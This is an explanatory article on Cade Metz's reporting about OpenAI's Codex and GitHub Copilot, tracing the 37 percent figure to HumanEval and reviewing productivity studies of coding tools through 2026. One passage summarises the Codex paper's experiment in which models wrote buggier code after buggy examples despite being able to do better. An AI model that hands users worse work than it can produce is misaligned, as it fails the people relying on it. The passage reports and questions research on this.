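# Cade Metz's reporting on OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and AI-written code

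## Codex and GitHub Copilot in the summer of 2021

Cade Metz is a technology reporter at the *New York Times* who covers artificial intelligence, driverless cars and robots. On 9 September 2021 the newspaper published his article *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code. That's Good News for Humans*. Metz presented Codex, a system from the San Francisco company OpenAI, as a helper that did not threaten programmers' jobs.

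The name Codex had then been public for about ten weeks. It first appeared on 29 June 2021, when GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, opened a technical preview of GitHub Copilot, a tool that ran on Codex. GitHub (2021) called Copilot an "AI pair programmer". Copilot works in a developer's code editor, where it uses the code already on the screen as context to suggest the next line or a whole function. The developer can accept, change or ignore the suggestion.

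In July OpenAI's researchers published a paper on the model behind the tool. On 10 August OpenAI (2021) opened an improved version to selected businesses and developers through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. This version worked in more than a dozen programming languages and was best at Python. It could take 14 kilobytes of Python code into account at once, compared with 4 for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020. It could also turn simple English commands into actions in other software. In the announcement, OpenAI divided programming into breaking a problem into simpler ones and matching those simpler problems to existing code. It wrote that Codex was best at the second activity, which it called "probably the least fun part of programming".

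OpenAI withdrew these models in March 2023, and in 2025 it gave the name Codex to a different product, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, so "the Codex model" is the safer name for the 2021 system.

### How OpenAI made the model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, so it can continue any text a user gives it. One such model, GPT-3, could already write simple Python programs from a description, although nobody had trained it to do so. Stanford CS25's *Transformers in Language*, a lecture by one of the researchers who built Codex, describes this as a surprise, because OpenAI had given GPT-3 little code to learn from and may even have filtered code out. The obvious next step was to train a GPT model on as much code as the team could find.

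Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described how they trained Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. They removed files that were probably machine-generated, had extremely long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes. They then took GPT models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on this code, a step called fine-tuning. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

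Models that started from GPT learned faster but, surprisingly, ended up no better than models trained from scratch, possibly because the body of code was so large. Codex's abilities came mostly from the code on GitHub. Because it was trained to predict that code rather than to write correct programs, it learned the habits of both good and bad programmers.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Researchers had mostly graded code-writing systems by comparing their output with a reference solution, word by word. This works badly for programs because two functions can look quite different and do the same job, and a single wrong character can break a function that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues checked BLEU, a common measure of overlap, and found that correct and incorrect programs often received similar scores.

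They decided to run the code instead, and wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to do so. Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs, along with a docstring that describes in English what the function should do. The model writes the body. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the function on various inputs and check the outputs. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes every test. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the model had been trained on so much code from GitHub, where solutions to well-known exercises are easy to find.

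Three of the problems show the range of difficulty:

- Adding one to every number in a list. The 12-billion-parameter model got this right in 90% of its attempts.
- Summing the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list. Here it succeeded 17% of the time.
- Writing the decoder for a function that scrambles text by rotating groups of three letters. It managed this in 0.5% of attempts.

The lecturer at Stanford put the first of these at the level of someone's first day of Python.

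A language model can give a different answer each time, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. The simplest way to estimate it would be to generate exactly k attempts and see whether one works, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones, and calculated

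pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. They then averaged the result over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures, and subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two are correct, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1 there are five possible selections, three of them failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Estimating pass@2 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, which is too low because it allows the same failed attempt to be picked twice.

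### Where the 37 percent comes from

Metz put the Codex model's success rate at 37 percent. He did not name a test, so the figure's source can only be inferred, but it closely matches a result on HumanEval.

The 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one try at each, far more than any other model Chen and colleagues tested. GPT-3 solved none, and the largest free model from Tabnine, a leading autocomplete tool, solved 2.6%. GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%. It had an advantage over GPT-3 because its training text included 95 gigabytes of material from GitHub, as The Next Web (2021) pointed out.

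Much of the Python on GitHub is material such as configuration files, scripts and stored data rather than self-contained functions, so the researchers gathered problems more like those in the test to train a second version. About 10,000 came from websites for programming contests and interview practice. About 40,000 more came from open-source projects with automatic tests, where the team could record each function's inputs and outputs. They dropped every problem that the first model failed 100 times in a row, since it was probably ambiguous or too hard. Further training on the rest produced Codex-S, which solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems in one try.

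This is very probably Metz's number, though someone would have had to drop the decimal from 37.7 instead of rounding it to 38. No other one-try score in the paper is close to it.

If the inference is right, the 37 percent figure is for a research model that had extra training on problems like those in the test. Copilot ran on a separate production version, and from August API customers had a still newer model. Chen and colleagues gave no HumanEval score for either, so the figure may not describe any product that programmers could use in September 2021.

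It also depends on allowing only one try per problem. When Codex-S had 100 tries at each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. The lecturer called this jump the "unreasonable effectiveness of sampling" and took it as a sign that the model was producing substantially different programs rather than repeating the same idea. A user gets only part of the benefit, because the 77.5% assumes that unit tests are available to find a correct program among the hundred. Without tests, the researchers could pick the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, and that attempt was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

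HumanEval was also an easy test. Its problems are short and self-contained, and the researchers themselves compared them to easy questions in a job interview. On APPS, a separate collection of programming problems by other researchers, the results looked very different. Most APPS problems call for a complete program that reads its input and prints an answer, and a solution fails if it runs too slowly. Chen and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter model on three levels of difficulty:

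| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Any of 100 tries | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Any of 1,000 tries | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| One try, after discarding programs that failed the sample tests | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

With one try, the model solved about one introductory problem in 24 and one interview-level problem in 700. These scores somewhat understate the model's ability, because it had no special training for APPS and, as the researchers noted, a different sampling setting would have improved the one-try scores. The last row shows that a simple check, discarding every program that failed the three worked examples supplied with each problem, raised the introductory score from 4% to almost 23%. But even a thousand tries left three quarters of the introductory problems unsolved, so a reader who took "37 percent" to mean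 37 percent of programming would have been badly misled.

### What the model did badly

Chen and colleagues reported that the model sometimes wrote code with invalid syntax or called functions that did not exist. It also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. When told to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of x, y, z and w, it left w unchanged and returned only z times w. The researchers expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course, and had read only a tiny fraction as much code, to solve more of the problems than the 12-billion-parameter model.

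Longer instructions were a more basic problem. To measure it, the team wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into increasingly long tasks. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, four extra steps reduce it at least sixteenfold. A human programmer who can carry out two such steps in a row can also carry out ten. The result suggests that the 2021 model was suited to filling in short functions while a person managed the overall design, and that it could not have built a large program alone.

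Security was another weak point. The researchers asked models of various sizes for code that sets up encryption, collected about 30,000 samples, and checked them for two practices that experts agree are insecure. One was using an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits, which is too easy to break. The other was using AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns. The models made these mistakes in a significant fraction of cases, and larger models were not clearly better. Code that avoided both mistakes could still be insecure. Chen and colleagues advised that qualified people review the model's output before running or trusting it.

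The most unusual experiment in the paper concerned misalignment, which the researchers distinguished from an inability to do what the user wants. They defined a model as misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can detect when the user wants A.

To test for this, they took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave the Codex models new problems, each preceded by three solved examples, which were correct in one condition and buggy in the other. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples. Telling them to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size.

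This is what one would expect from a system that learned to continue code in the style in which it began. Code on GitHub that contains one mistake usually contains others, so a buggy beginning makes a buggy continuation more likely. This is a problem for users of tools like Copilot, because programmers need good suggestions most when their files already contain errors.

It is less certain that this result should be called misalignment. The correct examples show that the models could write better code, but Chen and colleagues only assumed that the models could also recognise which kind of code the user wanted. They reasoned that a little fine-tuning would surely teach a model to recognise the instruction, but they did not carry it out. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that they disrupted the models' output, and thought this unlikely because GitHub is full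 of such bugs. The practical concern remains under either explanation. The trend with model size suggested that more data and larger models would not remove the problem and might make it worse, so the researchers proposed changing the training, for instance by filtering out buggy code or having people rate the model's answers.

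## What Metz's 2021 article claimed, and on whose word

Metz opened his September 2021 article in the *New York Times* with a test of Codex by Tom Smith, who ran an AI start-up called Gado Images. Smith gave Codex the sort of coding challenges that Google and Facebook set for job applicants. He asked for one program that replaces the spaces in a sentence with dashes and another that identifies invalid ZIP codes. Codex produced both instantly and then completed several more tasks. Smith called its performance "spooky to watch" and said that many people, himself included, would find such problems hard.

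Metz wrote that Codex seemed likely to replace human workers soon, but that Smith, after using it for several weeks, believed it posed no threat to professional coders and would make them more productive. Metz then extended the point to AI in general, writing in *AI can now write its own computer code* (2021), the version *Business Standard* syndicated, that even the most impressive AI systems had "ended up complementing human workers rather than replacing them".

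The middle of the article describes what Codex could do with a request in plain English, such as drawing snow falling on a black background. But some of its programs did not run, some had security flaws, and some were far from what the user wanted. Smith sometimes had to make a small change before the code worked, such as adjusting a command to suit his own software. Metz then compared Codex with other kinds of AI and ended by quoting Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, who said AI was "replacing no jobs" but was "taking away the drudge work from all of them at once".

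Metz made six claims about Codex and the people who might use it:

1. **Codex threatens no professional coder's job.** Smith said this of Codex, and Brockman said it of AI in general.
2. **It speeds programmers up.** Metz attributed this view to Smith and "many other experts" but gave no measurements.
3. **It can help novices learn.** Smith compared it to a personal tutor. Metz reported that Jeremy Howard, the founder of the AI lab fast.ai, also expected it to help beginners.
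4. **It is truly useful only to experienced programmers.** Metz inferred this from the small repairs that Smith had to make.
5. **It mimics what it has seen and cannot think on its own.** Metz wrote this in his own voice and named no source.
6. **The technology works best with humans at the controls.** Metz drew this mainly from Smith's experience with software for photo archives.

A tool that only experienced programmers can really use seems unlikely to teach beginners. A learner could perhaps ask Codex to explain existing code, which Metz said it did well, or to write short examples to study, but beginners are the least likely to notice mistakes in either.

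### The witnesses

Metz relied most on Smith, who supplied the opening scene, the verdict on jobs and the comparison with photo archives. Metz called him "a seasoned programmer". CGI Backgrounds' *Thomas Smith*, a short biography, describes him as a journalist, a photographer and the head of Gado Images, with a degree in cognitive science and more than ten years in the photography industry, but does not mention programming. Metz could still be right, since people who run small technology companies often write their own software, but the biography suggests that Smith was not one of the professional coders whose prospects he was judging. Gado Images lists historical collections from newspapers and universities among its material. Smith's business depended on AI, but Metz mentioned no tie to OpenAI beyond Smith's place in the test program.

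Ania Kubow, whom Metz introduced as another programmer, said only that Codex did what a user told it to do. PC Gamer's *This AI tries to code whatever you tell it to, even videogames* identifies her as a YouTuber who used Codex to make a simple website showcasing her work. Metz quoted nothing from her about employment.

Howard was the most qualified outside source. In *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021), he recalled showing in 2017 that a general language model could achieve leading results on many language tasks after fine-tuning. Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that the resulting paper had inspired GPT. Howard therefore had some reason to be proud of the technology, and he hoped it would lower the barrier to coding because that would help fast.ai's mission.

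Metz mentioned Joel Hellermark, a Swedish entrepreneur, in one sentence, without quoting him. Metz reported that Hellermark was trying to turn Codex into a teaching tool, so he had a commercial interest in the claim that Codex could help novices.

Brockman had the most to gain. A month earlier he had co-written OpenAI's launch announcement, which offered Codex to businesses free for an initial period. In August he had also told The Verge, as Futurism reported, that Codex "removes the drudge work" for existing programmers, and his closing remark to Metz applied the same idea to every job.

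Metz cited no labour economist, although his main conclusion was about jobs, and no security researcher, although he reported that the code could be insecure. He also quoted no early-career programmers, who might have had more to fear than the head of a company.

### From faulty code to safe jobs

Metz described the faults accurately, and more soberly than OpenAI's publicity did. In Axios' *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* (2021), Brockman described Codex as the start of being able to get a computer to do what you ask "in a capable, reliable way". Metz reported the 37 percent success rate and told readers that the code often contained mistakes and that someone had to check it. All of this agrees with the tests OpenAI's researchers had published.

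The claim that Codex only mimicked what it had seen was roughly right but too simple. Codex solved some of HumanEval's hand-written problems, so it was probably doing more than recalling old programs. It did much worse on longer instructions, which is better evidence that it lacked a programmer's grasp of a task. Metz could have reported that result instead of the vaguer statement that Codex "can't reason like a human".

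His argument was weaker when he moved from these faults to employment. He reasoned that because Codex often failed, a skilled person had to supervise it, and so that person's job was safe. This was sensible in September 2021, when no company could have replaced its programmers with a model that rarely solved even introductory problems from the APPS collection on the first try.

But Metz did not say how long the conclusion would hold, and there was already evidence that the technology's faults would shrink. Chen and colleagues had also tested smaller Codex models on HumanEval. With one try per problem, the 300-million-parameter model solved 13.2% and the 2.5-billion-parameter model solved 21.4%, compared with 28.8% for the 12-billion-parameter model. They described the improvement as smooth. Nobody could know how long it would continue, and it did not clearly extend to the security of the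 code, but readers still needed to know that the success rate was rising. In its report on the August launch, The Next Web had written that OpenAI's demonstration suggested AI "could quickly transform" programmers' jobs.

The need for a skilled person also doesn't determine how many skilled people an employer needs. Suppose a tool makes programmers 25% more productive. Eighty of them can then do the work of a hundred, so twenty jobs disappear unless customers want more software. If customers want 25% more, all hundred jobs remain, and if they want more than that, employers will hire. The claim that Codex speeds programmers up therefore supports the claim that it threatens no jobs only if demand for software grows at least as much as programmers' productivity.

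Metz did not discuss demand, but within two days readers raised it in the comments under Slashdot's *Can a Code-Writing AI Be Good News For Humans?* One warned programmers that if they became more productive, their co-workers would no longer be needed. Another replied that technology displaces workers in the short term but lets companies hire more of them later, as happened when cars replaced horses. A third called this Jevons' paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total demand for it. That commenter later conceded that the effect is not universal, but wrote that it is most common where the resource is a bottleneck, as skilled labour usually is.

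Brockman had made a similar case in public on the day of the August launch. In *No-code is code*, he and Hadi Partovi, who headed Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, compared Codex with the compilers and programming languages that had made coding easier in earlier decades. They argued that demand for software would keep growing and that the number of coders would rise. This is a better argument than any in Metz's article because it explains why a more productive programmer might keep the job. But it is also a forecast, offered without figures by one man who was selling the tool and another whose organisation wanted more children to learn programming.

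Metz's comparisons with other fields do not fill the gap:

- **Photo archives.** Gado Images had hoped to automate the sorting and captioning of old photographs. Its software could search an archive faster than people could, but a seasoned archivist still had to choose the best pictures and tag them properly. This supports the claim that people should review the output. Metz did not say whether the work now took as many archivists as before.
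- **Protein prediction.** DeepMind, an AI lab in London, had built a system that instantly identified the shapes of proteins, a task that had once taken scientists days or even years. Here a machine took over the whole task, and the scientists kept their jobs because they had other things to do. To apply this to programmers, a reader would have to know how much of their work consists of writing code.
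- **Warehouse robots.** Metz conceded that machines could replace workers in a few areas, but said that these were typically jobs the market was slow to fill. That was a fact about hiring in 2021. A shortage of workers can end while the machines remain.

### Howard's doubts in July

Metz quoted Howard saying the code was "not always correct, but it is just close enough". Seven weeks earlier, Howard had published a much less favourable review of Copilot. He called the tool "quite magical" to use but was not convinced it was a blessing, and thought it might be a curse.

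Howard's main complaint was that Copilot produced too much code, much of it poor. He asked for a function that would pack a folder into one file and optionally compress it. Copilot's version was repetitive and always compressed the file, and Python already included a better function for this. He also asked for code to fine-tune an image model. Copilot wrote nearly all of an 89-line program that did what he asked but, in his judgment, would train slowly and give poor accuracy. Howard wrote that his own library, fastai, could do it better in four lines. Length matters because somebody has to understand and maintain the code, and Howard pointed out that programmers spend most of their time designing, debugging and maintaining code.

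This limits any gain in speed. If a programmer spends a third of the day writing code and a tool halves that time, the programmer saves a sixth of the day, minus the time spent checking and repairing the result.

Howard's best example concerned beginners. A member of the fast.ai community had found Copilot invaluable for extracting the comments from Python code. A comment is a note for human readers that starts with a # sign and runs to the end of the line. The user had asked for a regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to search text. Howard made a similar request with a sample in which each comment followed code on the same line. Copilot's first pattern matched only comments at the start of a line, so it missed every comment in the sample. Its second corrected that mistake but still did not extract the text of the comment.

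Both mistakes were easy to fix, but the method itself was a more serious problem. A # sign inside quotation marks, as in `tag_prefix:str="#"`, is ordinary text, but the pattern would treat it as the start of a comment. Howard concluded that regular expressions cannot parse Python correctly, so the user had asked for the wrong kind of solution and Copilot had supplied it without flagging the problem.

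He then tried a web search. One result explained why a regular expression would not work and recommended a parser, a program that analyses the structure of code. Another showed how to solve the problem with a module that comes with Python. The search took a couple of minutes longer than Copilot, and Howard learned far more from it. An experienced programmer would probably reject Copilot's answer and search anyway, while a beginner would probably think the problem was solved, learn nothing about the limits of regular expressions and be left with broken code.

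Howard's example weakens the claim that Codex, at least in the form of Copilot, could act as a tutor. It also bears on the claim that the technology works best with humans in control, because Howard feared that people would control it badly. He described automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over other evidence, and anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. Copilot could trigger both because it offered code before the programmer had thought the problem through. Knowing about these biases is not enough to prevent them, he wrote, so warning users would not solve the problem.

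He did see good uses for Copilot, such as helping experienced programmers with an unfamiliar language, and he expected it to improve. He concluded that it might be a blessing for some people and a curse for others. Those it hurt might not notice for years that they were learning less and building up technical debt, the extra work created later by code that works now but is hard to maintain or secure.

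This doesn't prove that Metz misrepresented Howard, who may have been more favourable in the interview and whose post was about Copilot, not the newer version of Codex that OpenAI released in August. But Howard's doubts were easy to find. On 2 August, Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the unfulfilled promises of an artificial intelligence future* (2021) had called his post probably the most comprehensive analysis of the tool. Metz cited Howard in support of the view that Codex could help novices but left out his warning that novices might learn less.

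### What OpenAI's researchers had written about jobs

Chen and colleagues, including Brockman, had discussed the labour market in their July paper, briefly in the main text and at more length in an appendix. They called the analysis "highly preliminary", but it was more careful than the argument in Metz's article.

The paper gives good reasons to expect a small effect at first. Engineers spend part of their day conferring with colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading existing systems. Someone also has to describe each task precisely to Codex and review its answer, so even a perfectly accurate model would not reduce the labour cost of writing code to zero. The researchers also noted that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software developers separately from computer programmers. Developers earn more and have more duties besides coding, and the bureau expected demand for them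 to grow over the next ten years. This distinction would have helped readers who wanted to know whose job was safe, since an employer might need fewer programmers but more developers.

The researchers described several possible effects of later, more capable tools. The tools might displace some programmers or engineers and change the balance of power at work, or they might just make some engineers more efficient. They might also create an "illusion of increased efficiency", in which programmers produce more code, but sloppier code, and spend the time they save on reviewing and testing it. New work could appear as well. After GPT-3 came out, a few companies had begun to mention writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model, in their job advertisements. The researchers did not say which outcome was most likely. They thought that programmers who used Python, Codex's best language,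 might lose the most if such tools replaced human labour, or gain the most if the tools made them more productive.

They had even expected Codex to be strong on interview-style questions like Smith's, because it did relatively well on coding challenges, and suggested that employers might have to reconsider how they screen applicants. Smith's test was a poor guide to whether Codex could do a programmer's job, because it used the short, self-contained problems that suited the model best and left out most of the other work that programmers do.

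The paper also qualifies the claim about human control. Chen and colleagues agreed that safe use required human oversight, but warned that people, especially novices, might rely too much on code that only looked correct. They wrote that automation bias might become harder to guard against as models improved. People have less reason to check a tool's work when it rarely fails than when it fails half the time.

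Brockman's statement that AI "is replacing no jobs" does not contradict the paper, because he was speaking about the present and the paper warned that future tools might displace workers. But Metz gave him the last word without mentioning that Brockman had put his name to that warning two months earlier.

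## Metz's later reporting and the coding tools up to December 2026

Metz kept writing about AI-generated code after 2021, first about a legal dispute over Copilot's training data and later about agents that carry out whole programming tasks. Over the same years, researchers produced the measurements of speed that his first article lacked. But the tools changed so fast that programmers had often moved on to newer ones by the time a study appeared.

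### The lawsuit over Copilot

In November 2022 Metz reported that programmers were suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Takes Aim at the Way AI Is Built* (2022) reproduced part of his article, including a lawyer's remark that new technologies often raise questions no statute or earlier case covers.

The plaintiffs had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, which commonly require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice with it. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without that information. Metz had written in 2021 that Codex mimicked what it had seen, and the plaintiffs' allegation, if true, meant that some of this mimicry was copying.

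They have since lost part of the case. On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to remove copyright information from a work. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a second theory, about the code that went into the model, because the plaintiffs had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal, so the court did not decide whether the companies broke any agreement with the programmers.

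### From the next line to the whole task

Metz's next report on Codex appeared on 16 May 2025, the day OpenAI launched the Codex agent in ChatGPT. Chicago Star's *OpenAI launches Codex* cites the *New York Times* as reporting that OpenAI was also in talks to buy Windsurf, another AI programming tool, for about $3 billion. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) explained that the Codex name had returned in a new form.

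The original Copilot predicted how the code on the screen would continue. The programmer still had to find the right file, judge the suggestion, run the program and repair what broke. An agent starts from a description of the task. Suppose a website refuses to accept 29 February as a birthday. A coding agent would typically:

1. search the project for the code that checks dates and decide which files to change;
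2. edit those files;
3. run the project's tests and read any error messages;
4. correct the code and run the tests again, until they pass or it gives up;
5. submit the change for a person to review.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described an agent that does this in an isolated copy of the user's project, usually for between 1 and 30 minutes. Its model, codex-1, was a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. "Mimicry" describes codex-1 less well than the 2021 Codex model, which had only learned to continue code in the style in which it began, because codex-1 was also trained to make code work.

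Simple tests had already helped the 2021 Codex model with the APPS problems. An agent can go further by using error messages, which often show what to change. The agent can also make many of the small repairs that Tom Smith had to make by hand, which weakens Metz's argument that only experienced programmers could make good use of Codex.

But tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI told users that it was still "essential" to review all the agent's code before running it or adding it to a project.

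### Metz's article of February 2026

*A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026) opens much as Metz's 2021 article did, with an experienced programmer trying Codex, though this time Codex was an agent. Perry Metzger, who has built software since he was a teenager in the 1970s, had used it in January with his business partner to make an online word processor similar to Google Docs. Metzger said the project took two days with Codex and would have taken them at least two months on their own. Counting only working days, that is roughly a twentyfold gain, although the figure depends on his guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. His role had also changed. "Now, I supervise them as they do the work," he said.

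Share prices had fallen in early February, just before Metz wrote, because investors expected code generators to undermine established software companies. Many people had also begun to fear that large numbers of programmers would lose their jobs. Metz interviewed more than 50 AI researchers, programmers, security experts and others, and concluded that the tools were powerful but still needed extensive oversight.

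People with no programming experience could now build simple software. In January, lawyers, photographers and school principals had used Claude Code, a coding agent from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to make apps that organised their laundry or sent emergency texts. Metz argued that an application serving billions of people still required the planning and experience of someone like Metzger. The most complex applications also needed the enormous teams only large companies have.

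Metz wrote that most experts believed code generators would replace today's junior programmers, because using the tools felt like delegating to someone still learning the trade. They disagreed about whether the overall market for programmers would suffer. Metzger thought it would grow, and Grady Booch, a former chief scientist at IBM Research, said skilled programmers would have more work and more exciting things to do.

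Metz illustrated the dangers with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the technologist Matt Schlicht had built with the help of an AI bot. Thousands of bots joined within days. Security experts then found a hole in the site that exposed the private information of the people running the bots. Metz had claimed in 2021 that the technology works best with humans at the controls. That may be good advice, but Moltbook, though a single case, shows its weakness, which is that nothing forces people to check the code before they publish it.

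Metz also reported two studies from Carnegie Mellon University that, in his summary, found short-term gains in speed but a loss of quality that typically slows projects later. He wrote that some researchers and programmers dismissed such studies because they had not tested the newest systems. He ended with Metzger, who said that anyone building significant software without understanding what the AI was doing would soon be in trouble, but that he didn't know whether this would still be true in three or five years.

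This is a better article than the one from 2021. Metz relied on far more people, reported research that complicated Metzger's story and, with "At Least Not Yet", acknowledged that his verdict might not last. He no longer presented the technology as harmless to programmers' jobs, and the laundry apps contradict his earlier view that only experienced programmers could really use it. He still believed that serious software needs a skilled person in charge.

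### Measurements of speed and quality

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) was an early controlled trial of whether GitHub Copilot, then still running on the Codex model, made programmers faster. Participants had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were much faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) put that speedup at 56%, but added that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

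In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Carnegie Mellon researchers He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied the use of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in real projects. They searched GitHub for Cursor's settings files and found 806 projects that had adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, then matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

Cursor was not assigned at random, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. They modeled how activity and quality normally change, based on the months in which projects were not using Cursor, and used it to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool. The estimated effect is the average gap between that prediction and what happened. They measured the gap in logarithms, so a gap of g means a change of e^g − 1. For lines of code added, g was 0.2514, an increase of 28.6%. The method works only if adopters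 and non-adopters would have changed in similar ways without Cursor.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of agents, including the Codex agent and Claude Code. They separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. The table gives the average change after adoption.

| | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agent as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
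|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%, not significant | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

The averages don't show how quickly the Cursor gains disappeared. At their early peak, adopters added almost four times as many lines as predicted, but after two months the gain was gone, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, but complexity rose by about 9% even after the researchers adjusted for project size.

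The figures don't support technical debt as the main reason the gains faded, although Metz's summary encourages that reading. Hao He and colleagues calculated that complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the benefit of Cursor, and neither rose nearly that much. They thought it highly plausible that many developers had been excited by the tool, become frustrated with it and stopped using it.

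Metz also left out the most useful finding of the second study. Agents brought a lasting increase in output only where they were a project's first visible AI tool. On average, projects that already had an AI editor saw only a brief increase. These projects were larger and more popular, so reviewing the agents' work may have held them back. The estimates for this group are also less certain because there were only 73 projects for comparison.

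Neither study timed anyone at work, and writing more code does not necessarily mean making more progress. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used the equivalent of a coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used it chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

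The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The researchers cautioned that AI had little advantage in this setting because the developers knew their large and demanding projects very well. But the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be careful with estimates like Metzger's, since a programmer can be wrong about the size of a gain, or even about whether there is one. Still, it is hard to see how such an error could account for a word processor finished in two days.

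METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results four days after Metz's article. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both groups' ranges include no effect.

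METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR nevertheless judged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models were speeding developers up materially.

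### The reply that the studies tested older systems

The critics Metz mentioned were right about the dates. The first METR trial ended in June 2025, the Cursor data in August and the data on other agents in November. Many programmers noticed a jump in the tools' abilities just as the data ended. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the website of the programmer Martin Fowler, dates the jump to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The article quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

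Later measurements show that the systems improved greatly. The 2021 Codex model had struggled with instructions of only a few steps. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is strong evidence that such tools can do more than fill in short functions.

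In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from the same month, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents fail at more than half of these short tasks, even though models can manage 27-hour ones in METR's tests. A likely reason is that METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, so an agent can test its work against a clear goal. The tasks that come up in a research company often have vaguer goals and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The two results also come from different sets of tasks, so the hours are not directly comparable.

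FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures quality more directly by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, which means about half its changes were not good enough. FrontierCode sets a far harder standard than HumanEval, which is probably the source of Metz's 37 percent.

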